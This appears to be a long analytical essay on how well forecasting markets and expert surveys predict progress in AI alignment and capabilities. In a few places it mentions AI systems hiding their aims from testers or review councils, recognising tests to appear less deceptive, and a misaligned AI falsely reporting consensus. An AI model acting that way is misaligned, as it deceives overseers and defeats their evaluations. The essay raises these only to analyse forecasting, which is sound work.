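In the Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved*, the user Haifisch asked whether people would solve the control problem before anyone created "weak" AGI. Alignment would count as a solution, and so would a reliable way of restricting what an AI can do. To qualify as weak AGI, a single system only has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy, including a text-based Turing test and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

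The forecast was 10% in April 2022. By December 2024, 212 people had taken part, with a median forecast of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. A minority must have been much more hopeful than the rest. For example, if nine in ten forecasters had answered 1%, the others would have averaged 36%.

Forecasters came to expect AGI much sooner as the probability fell from 10% to 1%, so the fall doesn't necessarily show a loss of faith in alignment research. When they gave the 10% figure, they expected weak AGI in 2037. In October 2024, when the forecast on Haifisch's question was already 1%, they expected it in April 2028.

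The formula for two uncertain dates gives about a 3% chance of a solution coming before AGI if AGI is centred on April 2028 and the solution stays centred on 2055, as the 10% figure implied. Forecasters have also become surer about the date of AGI. In April 2022 they gave a little over a 25% chance that it would arrive before 2030 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2037. By mid-2026 the middle half of the Metaculus forecast covered only about three years, from September 2026 to November 2029. Reducing the standard deviation for AGI from 10 years to 5 lowers the chance of a solution coming first further, to 0.8%.

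So the whole drop could have happened without any forecasters changing their minds about alignment research, or because they grew more pessimistic about it. The single figure can't separate the two explanations, so forecasters would also have to give a date for the solution.

The low figure is even harder to interpret because, according to the Metaculus contest essay of April 2022, the question resolves "no" if people solve the control problem after AGI but before superintelligence. This seemed unimportant at the time because forecasters expected only about six months between the two. By mid-2026, the median answer to a similar question was 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. A solution found a year after weak AGI could therefore arrive before the systems that most worry alignment researchers, but the question would still resolve "no".

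As of mid-2026, Metaculus had not declared that weak AGI had arrived, and about 1,800 forecasters expected it in September 2027. On that forecast, researchers had little more than a year left to solve alignment before weak AGI.

### What OpenAI says about itself

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment with the goal of aligning superintelligence within four years. That month NMorrison (2023) asked whether the company would announce success by 30 June 2027, in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, from 215 people, and was still 1% on Metaculus in June 2026, from 218.

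This is weak evidence about progress in alignment research. OpenAI could announce a solution that most other researchers reject, or find one and keep it secret. A rival company or a university could find one first. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, which gave forecasters a good reason to expect no announcement, whatever they thought of alignment research elsewhere.

A Manifold user asked the reverse question in *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*. It resolves "yes" if OpenAI or one of its senior leaders admits after 2027 that the company hasn't reached its four-year goal. An admission still counts if it comes with optimism about the next few years. In February 2025, 23 traders put the chance at 24%.

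Together, the two forecasts imply about a 75% chance that OpenAI will neither announce success nor admit failure. This estimate is rough because the two crowds and time periods differ, but forecasters clearly think silence is the most likely outcome. A company has commercial and legal reasons to avoid both statements, and forecasters who consider those reasons can do well on either question without knowing anything about alignment.

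### One person's opinion

Other Manifold markets leave the decision to a judge. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had 163 traders. Its creator acknowledged that "significant breakthrough" was subjective and promised not to bet. The result had to be about as important to alignment as the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was to deep learning.

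The creator gave unusually concrete examples of what would qualify. Researchers might find the part of GPT-3 that does addition and edit it to introduce a chosen error, such as carrying a digit two places instead of one. They might predict from a model's weights alone whether it will pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Or they might catch a language model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and identify the conditions under which this develops. Any other result would qualify if the creator immediately recognised it as a breakthrough.

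None of this was used, because the creator had added that the market would resolve "no" if OpenAI dissolved the team first. OpenAI did, and the market resolved "no" in May 2024, more than two and a half years before the deadline. Traders who had bet against a breakthrough won because of a company reorganisation, so their success is no evidence that they understood the research.

A market can also depend on one person's beliefs. A related market listed under Manifold's *I make a contribution to AI safety*, "By 2028, will I believe that contemporary AIs are aligned (posing no existential risk)?", stood at 33% in January 2025. Three months later, according to Manifold's *How difficult do you think is AI alignment compared to other problems*, another market gave only a 4% chance that "we" would solve alignment by 2026. The first market's later deadline explains some of the difference, but its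 standard is also lower. Someone may believe that the AIs of 2028 pose no existential risk merely because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if there is no method for aligning stronger ones.

### Counting papers

Questions about counts leave less to the judgment of whoever resolves them. The Metaculus essay discusses two questions about the number of AI safety papers that researchers would post on a large preprint server. Researchers had posted 560 in the year to 14 January 2022. Forecasters expected the yearly rate over the five years from 2021 to average at least twice that, for a total of at least 5,600 papers. However, their median forecast for the ten years to February 2031 was less than twice the five-year figure.

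Taken literally, these forecasts mean that researchers will write fewer safety papers in the second half of the decade than in the first. With any steady growth, the ten-year total would be more than twice the five-year total, and at 20% a year it would be about 3.5 times as large. The essayist found a slowdown implausible and suspected that the search terms explained the forecasts. Researchers may adopt new vocabulary over ten years, and their papers would then not meet the question's criteria even if the field were growing quickly. Forecasters may also have answered each question without comparing the two.

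Even an accurate count of papers measures activity rather than progress. A paper that repeats an old experiment with a new model counts as much as one that solves a central problem. Some groups don't publish their safety work, and the essayist thought more might stop if they came to see publishing as risky. The essayist therefore called paper counts an unreliable proxy for progress and looked at money instead, using two questions about grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Forecasters expected the grants to increase moderately, but the essayist doubted that a lack of money was the field's main constraint.

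Questions about staffing have a similar weakness. Metaculus asked whether a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team, and by June 2026 it had resolved the 2026 part of the question as "yes". That is a worrying sign of one lab's priorities, but researchers at other labs could still have made excellent progress that year.

### Few forecasters and distant rewards

Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) concerns the share of experts who will consider that year's alignment techniques sufficient. It comes closest of any Metaculus question to measuring the state of alignment, but it is one of the least popular. It opened on 23 January 2025 and closes on 1 January 2030.

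| Date | Median forecast of the share | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.6% | 14 |
| March 2025 | 29.8% | 25 |
| July 2025 | 30.6% | 33 |
| September 2025 | 40.6% | 35 |
| June 2026 | 19.8% | 37 |

The January and March figures come from earlier snapshots of the Metaculus question, when fewer than 30 people had answered. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the forecast halved. Two newcomers can move a simple median of 35 answers by only one place in the ranking, so the fall must come mostly from earlier participants changing their forecasts or from the way Metaculus weights them. Any who changed their forecasts may have had good reasons, but a handful of people could have produced the whole drop, so it would be a mistake to report that experts lost half their confidence in alignment that year.

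Thin participation matters more on distant questions because nobody has a strong reason to correct a bad forecast. Suppose a Manifold trader thinks the 52% figure for 2050 should be 40%. She can buy a "no" share for 48 units of the site's play money, and it pays 100 if the question resolves "no". Her expected payout is 60, a gain of 25%. But she has to wait about 25 years for it, so the return is only 0.9% a year, and she could probably do better on questions that resolve next month. The price can therefore stay at 52% even though she thinks it is 12 points too high.

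The risk of catastrophe distorts the incentives further. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment, a 50% chance that they fail without any disaster, and a 20% chance that they fail and everyone dies. A trader who cares only about her winnings can ignore the outcome in which nobody survives to collect them. She would value a "yes" share at 30/80, or 37.5%, of its payout, although the true chance of success is 30%. The more dangerous people think failure is, the more such a market will overstate the chance of success.

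One Manifold user tried to deal with the long wait. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* has already resolved as "N/A", which cancels the trades, so traders don't have to leave their stakes there for decades. Its creator plans to resolve it again in 2060. Traders still have to wait until then to find out whether they were right, and the question covers only futures in which humanity survives.

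In a discussion of *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, one commenter called it insane that nobody ran well-funded, real-money markets on alignment, and wanted expert forecasters to be able to earn a living from them. Another replied that American law then prohibited real-money markets on almost everything except finance and perhaps elections. Real money would attract more traders, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for questions to resolve or help define what counts as a solution.

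Traders also have to worry about how a judge will interpret the question. Jacob Pfau, who works on alignment at Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that fewer than 5% of markets on Polymarket, a real-money site, end in disputes. He thought the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus were much worse. A forecaster who expects an arbitrary ruling has less reason to study the research.

### Letting later experts decide

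The usual remedy is to let future experts judge. They will know more than today's forecasters, and nobody has to define "solved" perfectly in advance. Examples include Apart Research's suggestion of a 15-person panel and the Metaculus question about a 2029 survey.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, makes the more general proposal of setting up "resolution councils", groups that investigate a question when it falls due and give their best estimate of the answer. Forecasters would predict that estimate. The writers would use a council to settle, for instance, how much computing power went into the largest training run, or how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI models. China is unlikely to publish its spending, but a council could examine budgets, chip purchases and other evidence that doesn't exist yet.

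The writers think a council would be less useful for estimating how much takeover or extinction risk would come from the first training run at least 10 times as large as GPT-4's. They note that the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". A council's usefulness for judging whether alignment is solved lies somewhere between these cases. By 2029 experts will have seen several more generations of models and will know which of today's methods failed. But they still won't be able to test a superintelligent system safely, and a model that can hide its aims from its testers can also hide them from a council.

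When a panel decides how a forecasting question resolves, its voting rule and membership can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose 60% of alignment researchers think the problem is solved, and an organiser picks 15 of them at random. If a simple majority is enough, the panel has a 79% chance of declaring alignment solved. If 12 of the 15 must agree, the chance is 9%, and if all of them must, it is about 1 in 2,000. If the organiser instead picks from a group in which only 30% think the problem is solved, the chance of a majority is 5%. A forecaster who doesn't know the voting rule or how the members will be chosen is therefore mostly guessing about those.

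A question that depends on a panel's verdict also can't be resolved until that verdict is published. In a Manifold market that DismalScientist (2024) created, traders bet on whether the next ESPAI survey would show a median risk of extremely bad outcomes above 5%. As the deadline approached, AI Impacts had still not published the 2024 results, and a trader asked whether the 2023 survey could be used instead. DismalScientist extended the deadline to wait for the 2024 results. The 2029 alignment question could have the same problem if nobody conducts a suitable survey.

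Another Manifold question, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, is about whether leading researchers and leading AIs will agree, a year after AGI arrives, on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Ten traders put this at 35%. The question's creator plans to resolve it mainly by asking three leading AIs. This would be quick and cheap, but it is circular when the subject is alignment, because a misaligned AI might have reasons to report that everybody agrees on a safe plan.

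Later experts' opinions are still worth forecasting. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that one highly informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their views. Someone who can't evaluate the technical evidence might sensibly treat a large shift in informed opinion as a reason to reconsider their own.

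The 30.6% in the Metaculus question from July 2025 is the forecast share of alignment experts who would be satisfied, whereas the 34% on Manifold three months earlier was the chance that more than half of AI researchers would consider alignment solved, so the similarity between the figures is a coincidence. Metaculus collects a range of possible shares from each forecaster, which also makes it possible to work out the chance that the share exceeds half. In July 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would exceed 51.5%, and therefore slightly more than a 25% chance that a majority of alignment experts would be satisfied.

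The Manifold figure is also conditional on AI not "taking off", or suddenly becoming far more capable, before 2030. Traders who think alignment will be solved only if AI progress is slow could give this market a 34% chance while thinking alignment is much less likely to be solved overall. The rise to 52% for 2050 has the same limitation, because AI that still hasn't taken off by then is probably hard to improve and may be easier to keep up with.

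### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a forecast of experts' opinions as if it were a forecast of events. The mistake was in the first report of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project to track what people expect from AI. The panel has more than 300 experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. It also has 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. According to the institute, they answer a new survey every month. Most of the experts' forecasts concern things anyone can check later, such as whether AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

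The problematic question was about AI capabilities. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The report and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented these figures as the probability of each scenario.

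A share and a chance can be very different. Let *p* be the probability that a panellist gives to rapid progress. Let *h* be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and *f* the share she expects to choose it anyway if it isn't. The share she should forecast is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Then she should answer 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Anyone who reported 35% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by about half.

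The error can go in either direction. The table starts from the published answer of 23% and works backwards to the probability behind it.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only a panellist who trusts the panel completely, as in the top row, can be sure the two numbers are the same. The institute didn't ask for the other two shares, so nobody can tell which row applies to which panellist.

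Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared it with an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning; her chance could well be 80% or 90%. Similarly, almost all volcanologists in 2050 will agree about whether a particular volcano has erupted since 2025, so the share who say it has will be close to 0% or 100%, even if an eruption in that period now seems about as likely as not.

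The blogger titotal then found three versions of the question in the report. Panellists had forecast a share of votes, but a footnote described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose a scenario, and the main text described them as the probability of the scenario itself. Even a perfect reasoner's answers to the three versions would differ. In titotal's example, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should therefore put the chance that the panel picks "rapid" at 36%.

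Probably few panellists worked this out. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question. If he and the report's writers could confuse the versions, other panellists probably did too, and the 23% may be an average of answers to different questions, which rewording the report can't fix.

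By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's writers, defended the question. He said that asking about the panel's verdict gave the institute a result it could reward forecasters for predicting, since people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been. His colleague Ezra Karger added that the format separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what he expects his peers to conclude. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this because the error affected only one of 18 questions.

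These are good reasons to ask about the panel's verdict, but not to ask only about that. As titotal pointed out, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panellists will choose at random. These two people might have completely different views of AI.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no lower option and might have taken "slow" as a hint about what was reasonable. Murphy replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. His reply clarifies what choosing "slow" meant,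 but the descriptions could still have influenced that choice. To find out whether they did, the institute would have to give some panellists different scenarios.

A better survey, titotal suggested, would ask each panellist for her own probability of each scenario, the probability that the panel will most often choose it, and the share of panellists who will agree with her if it happens. The first answer would show what she believes, and the institute could score the other two against the panel's votes. The institute moved partly in this direction in June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked, among other things, for timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

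The same approach would suit alignment. An organiser could ask an expert how likely researchers are to solve alignment by 2035, what share of her colleagues would recognise a solution if they had one, and what share would believe a false solution worked. The last answer may be the most useful, because a false belief that alignment is solved could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

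## How accurate the forecasters have been so far

Few forecasts about alignment have reached their target dates, so most of the evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from questions about AI capabilities. On those questions, experts and professional forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, although some people who expect AGI soon have predicted too much. The scored forecast most closely related to safety was made in 2021, and progress was slower than it predicted.

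### A safety-related forecast that was too high

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
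| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. In the robustness test, an attacker alters each photograph, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to try to make the classifier choose the wrong category. The score is the share of photographs that the classifier still gets right, so the best system failed on about one in three. The test is relevant to safety because a system that behaves well on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs designed to make it fail.

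Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. But the contest compared results with expectations and did not compare rates of progress. If the forecasters had predicted 60% for robustness, the same 66.6% would have looked like good news. Their robustness forecast was off by less than four percentage points, and they had given scores near the actual result a real chance, whereas the mathematics result was far outside the range they expected. The size of the mathematics miss was partly luck, because the 50.3% score came out on the date the forecasts were for.

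Robustness to altered photographs is also only loosely related to alignment. A classifier could score 100% and still be part of a system that pursues goals nobody intended. To show that safety research lags, someone would have to track several safety benchmarks for several years and compare how fast they improve with how fast capabilities improve. Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, covered the second-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so it provides no second test of robustness.

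Some forecasters learned faster than others. Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were close on both benchmarks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks him and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated. The Hypermind forecasters again put MMLU far too low, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had expected this, and he calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

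Hypermind's interface may have made its forecasters look more overconfident than they were, because it limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that used a tool without that limit. The mathematics score of June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

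### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored a larger set of forecasts, from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) grades the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

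Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
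| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts about climate technology help to explain this. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about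 AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have been more accurate because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, and not because they had better judgment.

Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

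The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had held particular views about long-term risk, that would have been a reason to trust one side in disputes such as the one in the institute's 2023 collaboration between people who disagreed about AI. The institute reports that the concerned participants in that collaboration put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

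The two could still be related despite that result, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose only a third of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as about 0.3 × √(1/3), or 0.17. With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed such a relationship. The score also mixes AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and accuracy on AI questions alone might have been more informative. Still, nobody can yet use the tournament to argue that better forecasters are more or less worried than others.

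### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest. Most of the 421 respondents found it through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, graded the answers.

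| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On FrontierMath, respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, were too pessimistic, while those who answered afterwards were slightly too optimistic.

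Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result, and these ranges show the same pattern. When Epoch's figures are pooled, about 81% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained the result, compared with 65% of those for revenue and public concern. The 81% figure is close to the ideal 80%, but it comes from only five outcomes, so a different result on one of them could have made over a hundred ranges wrong at once. Epoch also raised the OSWorld result after publication, which may have changed the 81% figure slightly.

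Three resolved questions were more closely related to safety, as they were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models' abilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

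AI progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the scenario's quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace that year. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

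The grade depends partly on what counts as the prediction. On one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the project's forecasting model. But the project's original published graph contained an error, and progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown there. The grade also depends on how the project combines the measures. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of grouping them by subject first, gives 75%.

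In spring 2026, LEAP's forecasters again underestimated AI progress on the same kind of coding task. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the median expert expected the 80% task length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the task length had risen by about 84% of the increase experts expected by the end of the year. Some of the surprise may be due to when METR tested a new model, but the experts' forecasts also had to allow for such releases.

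Older records don't show a consistent bias. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), an earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones from the 2016 ESPAI survey and found that only one had fallen outside the experts' 90% range, because AI had still not beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. That result is impressive only if the ranges were narrow, since wide enough ranges would nearly always include the outcome.

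### The Riemann hypothesis and a 60% forecast

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each one. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports the experts' answers for three dates.

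| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65.4% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% or more |

A little over a year later, AI had done it twice. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by an internal system on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

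These successful proofs are consistent with the median expert's forecast of a 60% chance of success by 2040. The 10% forecast for 2027 looks worse, but events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

One event can still change how likely each forecaster is to have been right. Suppose a 10% forecaster and a 44.5% forecaster had seemed equally likely to be right about 2027. The second gave success 4.45 times the probability that the first did, so the second now has an 82% chance of having had the better forecast. This doesn't show that the second forecaster is more reliable in general. Someone who gave 100% to every claim about AI would have got a perfect score on this question but a terrible one on many others. The three dates also amount to only one test, because the same proofs settle all of them.

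The experts' reasons may be more informative than their numbers. Some who gave low forecasts wrote that language models could not produce the deep new ideas required, and that AI would need an entirely different architecture. The proofs are strong evidence against that argument. Others, who may have been right, pointed to the Clay Institute's rules, which made an award by 2027 almost impossible however good the mathematics was. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute waits at least two years after publication, and for general acceptance by mathematicians, before it considers a prize. Some of the optimists were right partly for the wrong reason. They had relied on a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, but OpenAI solved one first.

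LEAP requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution, but it doesn't require the institute to award a prize. A majority of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute's president has called Alpöge's proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. If LEAP's organisers waited for an award, the 2027 question would resolve "no" and the 2030 question could resolve "yes", even though the mathematics was complete in 2026.

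Forecasters also had a chance to learn from the first proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The two surprises aren't independent, because anyone who underestimates how quickly AI is improving at mathematics will tend to miss both. They reflect one mistaken view of AI mathematics more than two separate errors. If they were independent, the chance of both would be about 1%, which would be strong evidence that the forecasts were overcautious.

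### Does accuracy on capabilities carry over to alignment?

Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions about many subjects, which suggests that part of their skill is general. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Forecasts of alignment also depend on forecasts of capabilities, because the arrival of AGI sets the deadline. In the earlier example with two dates, the chance of solving alignment first was 58%. If forecasters have put AGI five years too late, the chance is only 44%, even if they are right about alignment research.

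The case for more than that is weak. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 ESPAI survey, acknowledges that experts have done worse than crude extrapolation at predicting politics. It is more hopeful about forecasting AI, because performance in several areas had followed regular trends that experts could extend. Alignment has no such trend. Forecasters of benchmark scores also find out within months whether they were right and can adjust, while someone who forecasts whether researchers will align superintelligence may never get an answer that everyone accepts.

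The AI Digest survey gives a hint of how much this matters, since the same respondents were well calibrated on benchmarks but overconfident about revenue and public opinion, where they had less data. Alignment is probably even harder to forecast, and forecasters may not notice when a question is harder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said the Millennium question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the results would show whether it was.

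Accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle disputes even about capabilities. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. The same could happen with alignment if one researcher treats a fall in cheating on tests as real progress and another thinks the models have learned to recognise the tests.

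Forecasting the value of extra time raises another problem, because it means predicting what would happen under a condition, such as a government delaying AGI by a year. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. People may find conditional questions easier than AI forecasters do, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill at one type of question extends to another.

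It would also be a mistake to adjust alignment forecasts upwards just because people have underestimated AI, since the size and even the direction of the error depend on the field. In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. In the Hypermind contest, they underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in robustness.

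Much depends on how far researchers can turn alignment into tasks with checkable answers. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He meant this as a warning about AI that improves AI. If he is right, people may also be underestimating progress on the parts of alignment that researchers can test, such as finding planted flaws in a model. The proof gives much less reason for optimism about whether a system more capable than its testers will behave well when they can no longer check it, because nobody can check an AI's aims the way a computer could verify all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof.

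### Alignment predictions that can be graded

A few predictions with some bearing on alignment have already come due, and others will by early 2031.

| Prediction | Status | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to altered photographs in June 2022 (Hypermind) | Result lower than forecast | Reliability under attack |
| No unprompted incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023–2024 (*AI 2027*) | Disputed | Behaviour of deployed models |
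| OpenAI raises its danger ratings in 2025 (AI Digest) | Three rises | Dangerous abilities more than alignment |
| A leading lab has no safety team in 2026 (Metaculus) | Resolved "yes" | Staffing |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Due June 2027 | A company's statement |
| Users can know the true reasons for a system's choices in 2028 (ESPAI) | Due 2028, with no agreed test | Interpretability |
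| Share of LEAP experts who still consider false or invented answers a serious limitation | Survey due January 2031 | Reliability |

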